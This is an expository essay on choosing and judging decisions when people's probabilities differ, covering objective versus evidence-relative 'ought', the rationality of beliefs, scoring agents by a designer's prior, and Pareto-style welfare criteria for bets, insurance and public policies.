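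The last column of the table depends on what would have happened if Jill had given a different drug. But if a drug works only by chance, there may be no fact about what it would have done. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hajek argues that this kind of problem makes the foundations of objective consequentialism dubious, since objective consequentialism holds that an act is wrong if another available act would have had better consequences. One repair he considers is to judge acts by the probabilities of their consequences. We would then ask whether the choice was best under p instead of how it turned out.

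*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses a similar case that goes back to Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and flood water is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. At even odds, blocking a shaft saves only five on average. The rescuers should therefore block neither, although they know that blocking one of the shafts would save all ten.

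It also seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane avoid this conclusion by rejecting *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", for sentences of this kind. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, describes them as holding that any account of "ought" must make it relative to a body of information. An evaluator can accept this relativity without giving up *modus ponens*. Each "if" adds a fact to what the rescuers know, and the best act given that fact may differ from the best act without it.

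### Which "ought" comes first

Philosophers disagree about which of these verdicts determines what people ought to do. On the *objective* view, people ought to do what is best given all the facts, which amounts to using a p that gives probability 1 to the true state. On the *evidence-relative* view, which Zimmerman calls prospective, they ought to do what has the highest expected value on their evidence. On the simplest *subjective* view, they ought to do whatever they believe is best, but this gives Jill no guidance, because there is no particular drug she believes is best. On a more useful version, they ought to maximize $V_q$.

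Zimmerman (2006) defended the evidence-relative view, and in a later book he argued for it using the case of Jill. A conscientious person never deliberately does what they believe is wrong. Jill is conscientious, and she gives drug B knowing that it is not in fact the best drug. Zimmerman concluded that giving B can't be wrong, so the objective view must be false.

Objectivists can answer by separating wrongdoing from blame. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, imagines Chen, who flips a light switch to help someone find her wallet. Chen has no way of knowing that the switch is wired to a bomb, which kills twenty people. Graham holds that an objectivist can call this wrong but blameless, like taking someone else's identical coat by mistake. Chen would even have deserved blame for refusing to help. This answer is good for Chen, who didn't know about the bomb, but less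 convincing for Jill, because an objectivist would have to say that she knowingly does wrong and still deserves no blame.

Another objection is that nobody can follow the objective "ought" without knowing all the facts. G. E. Moore replied that we can be justified in saying that we ought to do something if it is probably the best act. That reply doesn't justify Jill in choosing drug B, because she is certain that it is not the best. Kolodny and MacFarlane add the example of a driver at a blind country crossroads. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best act. Suppose speeding gains 1, a crash loses 1,000, and the chance of a car is 0.01. The expected value of speeding is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. If the hazard were an equally likely puddle, and hitting it would lose only 10, the expected value would be 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. The driver needs to know how bad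 the outcomes are as well as which act is probably best.

Graham's reply to the objection is that critics rarely explain what it means for a moral theory to be usable, or by whom.

Advice causes trouble for the subjective view. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." The adviser disagrees with them about what they ought to do, not about what their evidence supports. One could say that the rescuers use a subjective "ought" and the adviser an objective one. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the two would then be talking past each other, and that two senses are not enough. In another version, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better, and can see that blocking A guarantees nine survivors, while blocking neither would either save all ten or drown all ten. Blocking A is then best on the adviser's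 evidence, but not on the rescuers' evidence or on all the facts.

If different bodies of information give different verdicts on what an agent ought to do, the result is what Jackson called an "annoying profusion of oughts". Graham and Zimmerman resist it because a conscientious person who asks what to do is asking one question. That is true of someone who still has to act and can use only the information they have. But an evaluator looking back at a choice can give several verdicts without contradiction, as long as they state the information each one is based on.

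One of Smith's two objections to Zimmerman's argument concerns certainty. Zimmerman lets a conscientious person risk doing wrong, but not do what they are certain is wrong. Suppose Jill is 99.998 per cent sure that the objective view is correct, and so that giving drug B is wrong. She should still give it, and Smith sees no reason why adding the 0.002 percentage points that would make her certain should change that.

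The other objection applies Zimmerman's argument to his own evidence-relative view. Harry, a doctor, can't estimate any probabilities, but he knows that the worst result for his patient is −30 with no treatment, −110 with one treatment and −160 with another. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, to avoid the risk that the patient loses the use of the hand. Harry would then knowingly do what is wrong according to the evidence-relative view, so the same argument would refute that view. Smith concludes that the argument is faulty, not that doctors should always avoid the worst case.

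Zimmerman could reply that the colleague's calculation uses the colleague's evidence. Harry doesn't know which treatment is better, so doing nothing may still be best on his own evidence. The reply fails if the colleague is reporting something that Harry's own evidence supports but that he hasn't had time to work out.

Muñoz and Spencer argue in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’* that people should not always do what they know they objectively ought to do. The rescuers know that they objectively ought to block the shaft with the miners in it. They therefore also know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, just as someone who ought to call their aunt ought to call someone. Yet they should block neither shaft. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) rejects the step from the specific act to the general one, because blocking a shaft might mean blocking the wrong shaft and killing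 everyone. The outcome of "block a shaft" in each state depends on which shaft is blocked, so an evaluator can avoid the dispute by judging only fully described acts such as "block shaft A".

### Consistent and deluded

The evidence-relative view assumes that evidence can show a belief to be wrong, but Savage's postulates require only that an agent be consistent. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a graduate student who may satisfy all of these postulates and still be deluded. He gives probability 1 to being one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes's theorem and concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to recognise his ideas.

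He keeps the delusion because he is certain of it. Suppose a brilliant student fails each exam with probability 0.05 and an ordinary one with probability 0.5. Someone who started out 99.9 per cent sure of being brilliant would be at about even odds after three failures, but someone who started out 100 per cent sure would never change their mind.

Economists usually treat beliefs like tastes and ask only that they be consistent. Gilboa and colleagues think that even consistent beliefs can be irrational. For example, it is irrational to believe that smoking is harmless, whereas liking or disliking the smell of tobacco is a matter of taste.

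Gilboa and colleagues distinguish beliefs that people can justify with evidence, beliefs that don't conflict with the evidence, and beliefs that the evidence contradicts. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of a flood between 0.03 and 0.12. An owner can justify believing that the probability lies in this range. A belief of exactly 0.07 doesn't conflict with the evidence, but it is more precise than the evidence warrants. The evidence contradicts a belief of 0.02. An owner who keeps the whole range may violate Savage's postulates, so Gilboa and colleagues conclude that satisfying the postulates is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational beliefs.

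A follower of de Finetti would reply that p is only someone else's belief. The evaluator who calls the student deluded has a prior under which exam results are evidence of talent, and the student has a different prior. Gilboa and colleagues give this reply some support by pointing out that economists often describe states in enough detail to include everything anyone could learn, which leaves no information for choosing a prior. But they think this is a reason to admit that one has no single probability rather than to accept every prior.

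The subjectivist is right that the evaluator's position isn't neutral, but that doesn't make the two beliefs equally good. The student presumably accepts exam results as evidence about other people, and he can't defend making an exception for himself to anyone who doesn't already share his opinion of himself. An evaluator can defend p = 0.10 to people who began with quite different opinions by showing them the street's record. A subjectivist can recognise that difference without believing in a true p.

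### Why good results do not settle the question

Perhaps the evaluator could avoid the argument by checking whose beliefs lead to better results. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that performance alone can't show which beliefs are rational. They consider several things that "performing well" could mean:

- *Never choosing a plan that is certain to be worse than another.* An owner with q = 0.02 and an owner with q = 0.10 can both manage this, so the test does not choose between their beliefs.
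- *Doing well in the long run.* The guarantees that some methods offer assume that the agent can see the results and try again after a mistake. Some mistakes are permanent.
- *Having done well so far.* A record of success matters only if the same causes are still at work. People's instincts may be good at judging character and bad at predicting share prices.

Luck can also produce a good record. If p = 0.10, an owner who declines the policy for ten years has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no flood and saving 50. On average, declining loses 50 over the ten years compared with insuring, but calculating that average requires p, the probability in dispute.

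*Winning isn't enough* concludes that people also need principles that they don't justify by results, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. Where such principles don't settle a question, it favours suspending judgement. The flood record can still change the mind of anyone who accepts that the river will go on behaving as it has. Gilboa and colleagues make the related point that evolution may well have equipped people to judge whether meat is rotten but has had little chance to prepare them for global warming.

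### Scoring an agent by its own prior

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, note that researchers often treat the prior in their models as the agent's own initial belief. If a designer chose that prior, however, it is part of the agent's program, and an evaluator should assess it along with the rest. Marklund and colleagues therefore measure performance using the beliefs of the designer or a third party.

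Suppose a town is choosing a controller for its flood gate. Keeping the gate closed for a year costs 5 in lost trade, and a flood through an open gate costs 100. Each controller has a fixed, built-in probability of a flood and picks the best act under that probability. The designers believe the probability of a flood is 0.10.

| Built-in probability | Act | Value under its own prior | Value under the designers' prior |
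|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave open | 0 | −10 |
| 0.02 | Leave open | −2 | −10 |
| 0.10 | Close | −5 | −5 |

By its own prior, every controller makes the best possible choice, because

$$\max_f V_q(f)-V_q(f_q)=0$$

whenever $f_q$ is the best act under q. This score tells the town only that the controllers calculate correctly. Comparing the values themselves is even more misleading, because it puts the controller that rules out floods first.

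Marklund and colleagues define performance as the expected total of discounted rewards, averaged over everything the designer is uncertain about. *Empirical uncertainty* is about facts of the world, such as how often the river floods. *Specification uncertainty* is about things the designer could write down with enough time but hasn't yet, including the designer's own preferences. The rewards are therefore also the designer's, whereas someone evaluating a homeowner uses the homeowner's utilities.

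For example, suppose the designers haven't worked out whether closing the gate costs the town 3 or 13, and think the two equally likely. If they build a controller that always closes the gate, its average performance is −(3 + 13)/2 = −8. If they first work out the cost and build it in, the controller closes the gate when the cost is 3 and leaves it open when the cost is 13, so the average is −(3 + 10)/2 = −6.5. Both averages are taken before anyone knows the cost, so they measure the design process rather than one finished controller.

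Because the prior is a component of the controller, a mismatch between it and the designers' beliefs can be useful. Suppose the designers think a flood has probability 0.04 and would also cut off the hospital, raising the loss to 150. Closing the gate means a loss of 5, and leaving it open means an expected loss of 6. A controller that counts only 100 of the flood loss would leave the gate open with a built-in probability of 0.04, but close it with 0.06. The designers therefore do better by building in 0.06, although nobody believes that is the probability of a flood.

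### When the designer's prior is wrong too

The designers' score depends on their own prior, which may also be wrong. An inspector with better flood records can separate errors in building the controller from errors in the designers' beliefs. Suppose closing costs 5 again, a flood costs 100, and the inspector's p is 0.10:

| Designers' belief | Built-in probability | Act | Cost under the designers' belief | Cost under the inspector's p |
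|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | Leave open | 5 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | Leave open | 0 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | Close | 3 | 0 |

In the first case, the designers built the wrong controller by their own standards. In the second, they built the controller they wanted, but their belief about the river was wrong. In the third, the two errors cancel out, so the inspector is satisfied with the controller even though the designers are not.

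The inspector may also be wrong, but some conclusions don't depend on the exact value of p. Closing the gate is the better choice for any p above 0.05, as is buying the insurance. Whatever p is, a controller that closes the gate only after the flood water has come through does worse in a flood than one that leaves it open, and no better in a dry year.

Marklund and colleagues also compare performance with a *baseline*, the value of not deploying an agent at all. If the gate stays open without a controller, the inspector's baseline is −10. A controller that always leaves it open adds nothing, and one that always closes it adds 5. Performance below the baseline is harmful, but the harm may be minor, such as a robot knocking over a vase. To measure how severe the harm is, they add an *orthogonal value*, the value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. The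 further performance falls from the baseline towards this value, the more catastrophic it is. Both values are averages under a prior, so an evaluator whose prior is wrong may also misjudge how serious a failure would be.

The town can record the river's height even while the gate is closed, and so eventually find out whether 0.02 or 0.10 was closer. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that people have no such record for the results they care about most, such as whether an intervention on an advanced AI system leads to catastrophe. An evaluator of such a system has to rely on indirect evidence and judge how far it applies.

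## Judging trades and policies when beliefs differ

A regulator who approves trades, or a town deciding whether to build a bridge, has to judge a choice that affects several people. Economists usually start from the *Pareto principle*, under which one option is better than another if everyone involved prefers it. The principle is hard to reject when people know what they will get, but it is less convincing when they disagree about probabilities, since each may agree to a trade only because they think the others are wrong.

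### A bet that destroys a pillow

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, describe a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about what is inside a pillow. Joe gives a natural filling probability 0.9, and Bob gives it 0.1. If the filling is natural, Bob pays Joe 100, and otherwise Joe pays Bob 100. They can find out only by cutting the pillow open, and a new one costs 50. In slides with the same title, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012) have the two men share this cost, so each expects to gain

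$$0.9\times 100-0.1\times 100-25=55.$$

(In the 2014 paper the winner pays the whole 50, and each expects 35.)

Both men want to bet, so the Pareto principle favours betting. But if we use one probability r of a natural filling for both men, Joe gains 200r − 125 on average and Bob gains 75 − 200r:

| Probability of a natural filling | Joe's average gain | Bob's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
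| 0.9, Joe's belief | 55 | −105 | −50 |
| 0.5 | −25 | −25 | −50 |
| 0.1, Bob's belief | −105 | 55 | −50 |

The 100 only changes hands, so whatever the probability, the two men together lose a pillow.

### Judging by every average of the beliefs

Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that a planner knows some of the beliefs are distorted but doesn't know which. The planner therefore considers every weighted average of the agents' beliefs,

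$$p_h=\sum_i h_i q_i,\qquad h_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i h_i=1,$$

and uses the same $p_h$ to work out everyone's expected utility. Their *belief-neutral* criterion has two versions.

One version adds up people's utilities, with a fixed weight for each person. An allocation x is *belief-neutral superior* to y if the weighted total of expected utilities is at least as high for x as for y under every $p_h$, and higher under at least one. With equal weights and risk-neutral bettors, not betting is superior because it saves 50 under every $p_h$. If Joe's utility counts three times as much as Bob's, the bet is worth 3 × 55 − 105 = 60 under Joe's belief, and this version gives no ranking.

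The other version doesn't use weights. An allocation is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every $p_h$, some feasible alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is *belief-neutral efficient* if no such alternative exists under any $p_h$. The alternative can be different for each $p_h$. Under Joe's belief, Bob could give Joe 55 instead of betting, which would leave Joe as well off as the bet does and Bob 50 better off. Under Bob's belief, the same holds with Joe giving Bob 55. A suitable payment exists for every average of the two beliefs, so the bet is belief-neutral inefficient.

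### Asking for one shared probability

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, make a smaller change to the Pareto principle. A person is *involved* in a move from g to f if it changes their utility in at least one state. Then f *no-betting Pareto dominates* g if someone is involved and

1. everyone involved strictly prefers f under their own belief, and
2. there is a single probability $p_0$ under which everyone involved would have a higher expected utility with f.

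Nobody has to hold the belief $p_0$. In the pillow bet, Joe gains only if r is above 0.625 and Bob only if r is below 0.375, so there is no single probability at which both gain.

The same is true of any bet between people whose starting wealth is certain and who don't enjoy risk, because a bet creates no wealth and so cannot raise everyone's expected wealth under a single probability.

Even when the parties to an insurance contract disagree, the contract can pass a test that requires both to want it at some shared probability. Suppose the owner with wealth of 125 and square-root utility could lose 100 in a flood, and a risk-neutral insurer offers full cover for 5. The owner believes the probability of a flood is 0.10 and the insurer believes it is 0.02, so both want the contract. They would also want it if both believed 0.04, because the owner would pay up to 5.5 and the insurer would expect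 to pay out only 4. The same is true of any shared probability between about 0.037 and 0.05. The belief-neutral criterion also favours cover, because it moves the risk from a risk-averse owner to a risk-neutral insurer whatever the probability of a flood.

The two criteria come apart in other cases:

| Situation | Belief-neutral criterion | No-betting dominance |
|---|---|---|
| The pillow bet | Betting is inefficient | Neither option dominates |
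| The same bet with nothing destroyed | Betting and not betting are both efficient | Neither option dominates |
| Owner believes 0.10, insurer 0.02, price 5 | Full cover is efficient, no cover is inefficient | Full cover dominates |
| Owner believes 0.02, insurer 0.04 | No cover is inefficient | Full cover dominates at no price |

No-betting dominance does not rule out the pillow bet, because "no bet" would dominate only if both men preferred it under their own beliefs, and both prefer to bet. But it also does not approve a bet that destroys nothing, which the belief-neutral criterion accepts if the bettors are risk-neutral. If they are risk-averse, that bet is belief-neutral inefficient too, because it makes both incomes uncertain without raising the total.

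In the last row, the owner would pay at most 2.75 and the insurer wants at least 4. Under any single probability from 0.02 to 0.04, some price would benefit both. These prices range from 2 to 2.75 if the probability is 0.02, and from 4 to 5.5 if it is 0.04. The planner can therefore say that the owner should have cover, but not what it should cost. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest treating an inefficient allocation as worse than any efficient one. This goes too far, because full cover at a price of 50 is also efficient, and the owner would be much better off uninsured.

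### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Policies can have the same problem as bets. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Everyone in the poor country wants a bridge to the neighbour. One group considers the traditional way of life backward and expects the bridge to end it. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience.

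Suppose having no bridge is worth 0 to both groups. The modernisers would dislike a bridge that changed little, because its small comforts would help the old ways last.

| Group | Belief that the bridge transforms the country | Utility if it does | Utility if it does not | Expected utility, own belief | Expected utility at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisers | 0.9 | 10 | −4 | 8.6 | 3 |
| Traditionalists | 0.1 | −12 | 4 | 2.4 | −4 |

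Everyone voted for the bridge because the groups' opposite beliefs offset their opposite tastes. Under a shared probability r, the modernisers gain only if r is above 2/7 and the traditionalists only if it is below 1/4. If the planner counts the two groups equally, the bridge lowers total utility by 2r, whichever average of their beliefs is used for r.

Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*. He argues that a preference should count with a planner because of the reasons behind it, and here the reasons contradict each other. The agreement therefore gives the planner no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse it. His argument doesn't depend on anyone being irrational. By his definition, agreement on the insurance contract priced at 5 is also spurious, because the owner and the insurer have different probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues are more lenient and accept the contract because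 it doesn't depend on that disagreement.

A planner who averages the two beliefs and adds up the utilities also violates the Pareto principle, by rejecting a bridge that everyone wants. Mongin proved in 1995 that this conflict is general. If people's beliefs and tastes differ enough, a planner who satisfies Savage's postulates and follows every unanimous strict preference must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. In 2004 Gilboa, Dov Samet and Schmeidler avoided the conflict by having the planner follow unanimous preferences only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. The planner can then average both beliefs and utilities.

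### When the criteria give no ranking

Both criteria leave many pairs of options unranked. Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate this by changing Bob's probability that the pillow is poisonous to 0.9, while Joe's is 0.1. If it is poisonous, Bob wins the 100, nobody replaces the pillow, and Bob gets a further benefit of 100 from its removal. The total gain is −35 under Joe's belief and +85 under Bob's, so the belief-neutral criterion cannot rank the options. No-betting dominance doesn't approve the bet either, since Joe gains only if the probability of poison is below 1/3 and Bob only if it is above. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases. That is a workable default for private trades, but it doesn't help a town that has to decide about a bridge.

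Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, provides a complete ranking. His planner values a policy f at

$$V(f)=\min_p\Big\{E_p[u_0(f)]+\lambda\min_{q\in Q_0}D(p\,\|\,q)\Big\},$$

where $u_0$ is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities and $Q_0$ is a set of averages of their beliefs. This is the cautious rule for someone who fears that all their models are wrong, applied to a whole society.

With λ = 50 and equal weights, the poisonous-pillow bet is worth −45.0 under Joe's belief and +46.6 under Bob's. If $Q_0$ contains every average of the two beliefs, the bet's lowest value is still −45.0, and the planner forbids it. Including the averages makes no difference because the lowest value always comes from one person's belief.

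Mudekereza also lets the planner choose $Q_0$ to make the best available policy worth as much as possible. He proves that the planner then picks a single individual's belief. Here the planner would pick Bob's, because betting is worth 46.6 under it, while the best option under Joe's belief is not betting, worth 0. So the same planner now approves the bet. This choice seems hard to justify for a planner who worries about distorted beliefs, because picking the belief that makes the best policy look most attractive is close to wishful thinking. The ranking is complete, but in this case whether the planner approves the bet depends entirely on how the planner chooses $Q_0$.

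Averaging becomes possible again under stricter conditions. Each person must have a set of beliefs instead of one, these sets must overlap, and each person must care about something that no one else cares about. The planner must also accept any policy that everyone prefers under all of their own beliefs, which limits $Q_0$ to beliefs found in everyone's set. Suppose Joe and Bob each consider every probability within a KL divergence of 0.368 from their best guess. The only probability in both sets is then 0.5, at which the bet is worth −17.8. If the sets were any smaller, they wouldn't overlap, and the planner would have to adopt one man's beliefs and tastes.

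### When everyone may be wrong

The true probability may lie outside the range of the agents' beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion can miss losses from a mistake that everyone shares. A planner with other evidence can widen the range. This problem does not arise in the original pillow bet, where the loss is 50 under any probability.

Gilboa and colleagues allow $p_0$ to be any probability, because when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and they may all be. But this makes trades too easy to approve. If someone adds a far-fetched state in which a trade makes everyone rich, a $p_0$ that gives this state enough weight will justify the trade, even if all the parties consider the state impossible.

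*Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu, 2017) prevents this by requiring $p_0$ to match the agents' probabilities for any event whose probability they all agree on. Its example is another pillow, which costs 90. Alice and Bob agree that the probability it contains goose down is 0.1. If it does, they can resell it and gain 30 each.

| Filling | Alice's belief | Bob's belief | Alice's gain | Bob's gain |
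|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose down | 0.1 | 0.1 | 30 | 30 |
| Feathers | 0.1 | 0.8 | −100 | 10 |
| Polyester | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 | −100 |

Each expects to gain 1. If they shared probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, both would still expect to gain, so the bet passes the no-betting test. But nobody thinks goose down has probability 0.7. If the probability of goose down is fixed at 0.1, the two together lose 75 on average, so the bet fails Qu's test.

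Qu's rule relies on people being right when they agree, which isn't always the case. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and a planner asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball answers 0.1, because the other person probably drew a black one. Someone who drew a black ball answers 0.9. If both answer 0.1, the planner knows that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. Yet every average of their beliefs is 0.1, and Qu's rule would also require the planner to use 0.1. The two people would correct their answers as soon as they heard each other's, so a planner should find out whether people have shared what they know before relying on a probability they agree on.

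### A shared set of probabilities

Some trades are reasonable even though no single probability would lead both parties to expect a gain. Suppose one neighbour owns a ticket that pays 100 if the river passes a certain mark this year, and another owns a ticket that pays 100 if it does not. For a fee of 5 each, they can pool the tickets and have 45 each for certain. If both are risk-neutral, the first expects to gain only if the probability of passing the mark is below 0.45, and the second only if it is above 0.55. No probability meets both conditions, so the trade fails the no-betting test. But if both know only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 and plan for the worst case, each values their own ticket at 30, so both want to trade.

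Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, extend the test to such people. Instead of one shared probability, it asks for a shared set C under which nobody's worst case gets worse:

$$\min_{p\in C}E_p[u_i(f)]\ \ge\ \min_{p\in C}E_p[u_i(g)]\quad\text{for everyone involved.}$$

The neighbours pass the new condition with C from 0.3 to 0.7. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* also proves that this condition is equivalent to the old one when everyone's initial wealth is certain, so it still rules out ordinary bets. Under the belief-neutral criterion, which assumes expected utility, the neighbours' fees of 10 would count as waste.

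### Stopping people from trading

Gilboa and colleagues compare two trades with the same mathematics to answer the objection that a planner shouldn't interfere when adults agree to trade. In the first, Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple because she prefers apples and he prefers bananas. In the second, Ann and Bill bet on whether oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the probability is 2/3, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. Nobody can show that Alice's taste is mistaken, but Ann and Bill can't both be right. Gilboa and colleagues concede that this reply won't work against someone who treats probabilities as mere parameters.

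Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that even a libertarian objects to people harming others, and Joe believes he gains 55 from the bet by costing Bob 105. They call this an externality, though they admit in a footnote that one of the three disagrees with the term. They also want evidence that beliefs are distorted before a planner steps in. Joe and Bob might just enjoy betting, for example, which the planner can check by asking them. As evidence of distortion, they cite people who buy shares in their own company or industry and tend to lose money. These people aren't spreading their risks, which would mean investing elsewhere, and if they had useful inside knowledge, they would tend to make money.

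A policy can still meet the belief-neutral criterion when everyone affected opposes it. Brunnermeier and colleagues use the example of motorists who know the average accident rate but think that accidents happen to other people. Suppose, similarly, that every owner in a town knows that a tenth of the houses flood each year but puts the chance for their own house at only 0.02. A flood door costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100. At those odds, each owner refuses to buy one. Yet under every average of their beliefs that fits the town's rate, doors for all would save an average of 5 per house after the cost of the door. A rule requiring doors would therefore be belief-neutral superior, but it could never qualify as an improvement under no-betting dominance, because every owner opposes it.

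In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) consider a stricter standard for voluntary trades, *unanimity Pareto dominance*. It requires every party to gain under every party's belief, so that nobody thinks they are exploiting someone else's mistake. The insurance contract priced at 5 fails this standard because, under the insurer's belief, the cover is worth only 2.75 to the owner. A start-up deal in the same paper meets it. Agnes gives her company a 0.9 chance of success, and Barry, a risk-neutral investor, gives it 0.3. Barry puts up 1 million dollars in return for half the profit, so he gains 4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses 1 million if it fails. The deal is good for him if the probability of success is above about 0.18, and for Agnes if it is above zero.

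For regulation, Gayer and colleagues prefer the no-betting test because it blocks fewer trades and a regulator can apply it without knowing what anyone believes. The parties would list the states, their positions before and after the trade, and one probability under which nobody loses. The regulator would specify which utility functions they may use and would have to check the list of states, since the parties could otherwise invent one that justifies their trade. It would also need to check combinations of trades, because two trades that each pass can add up to one that no shared probability supports. However, if everyone's initial wealth is the same in every state and the trades only move existing wealth around, no series of approved trades can add up to a bet.

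The objection that restricting bets is paternalistic is weakest when the money being bet belongs to other people. People may have a right to bet their own savings on an unusual opinion, but a pension fund cannot claim that right on behalf of members who never chose its beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is especially strong for such funds.
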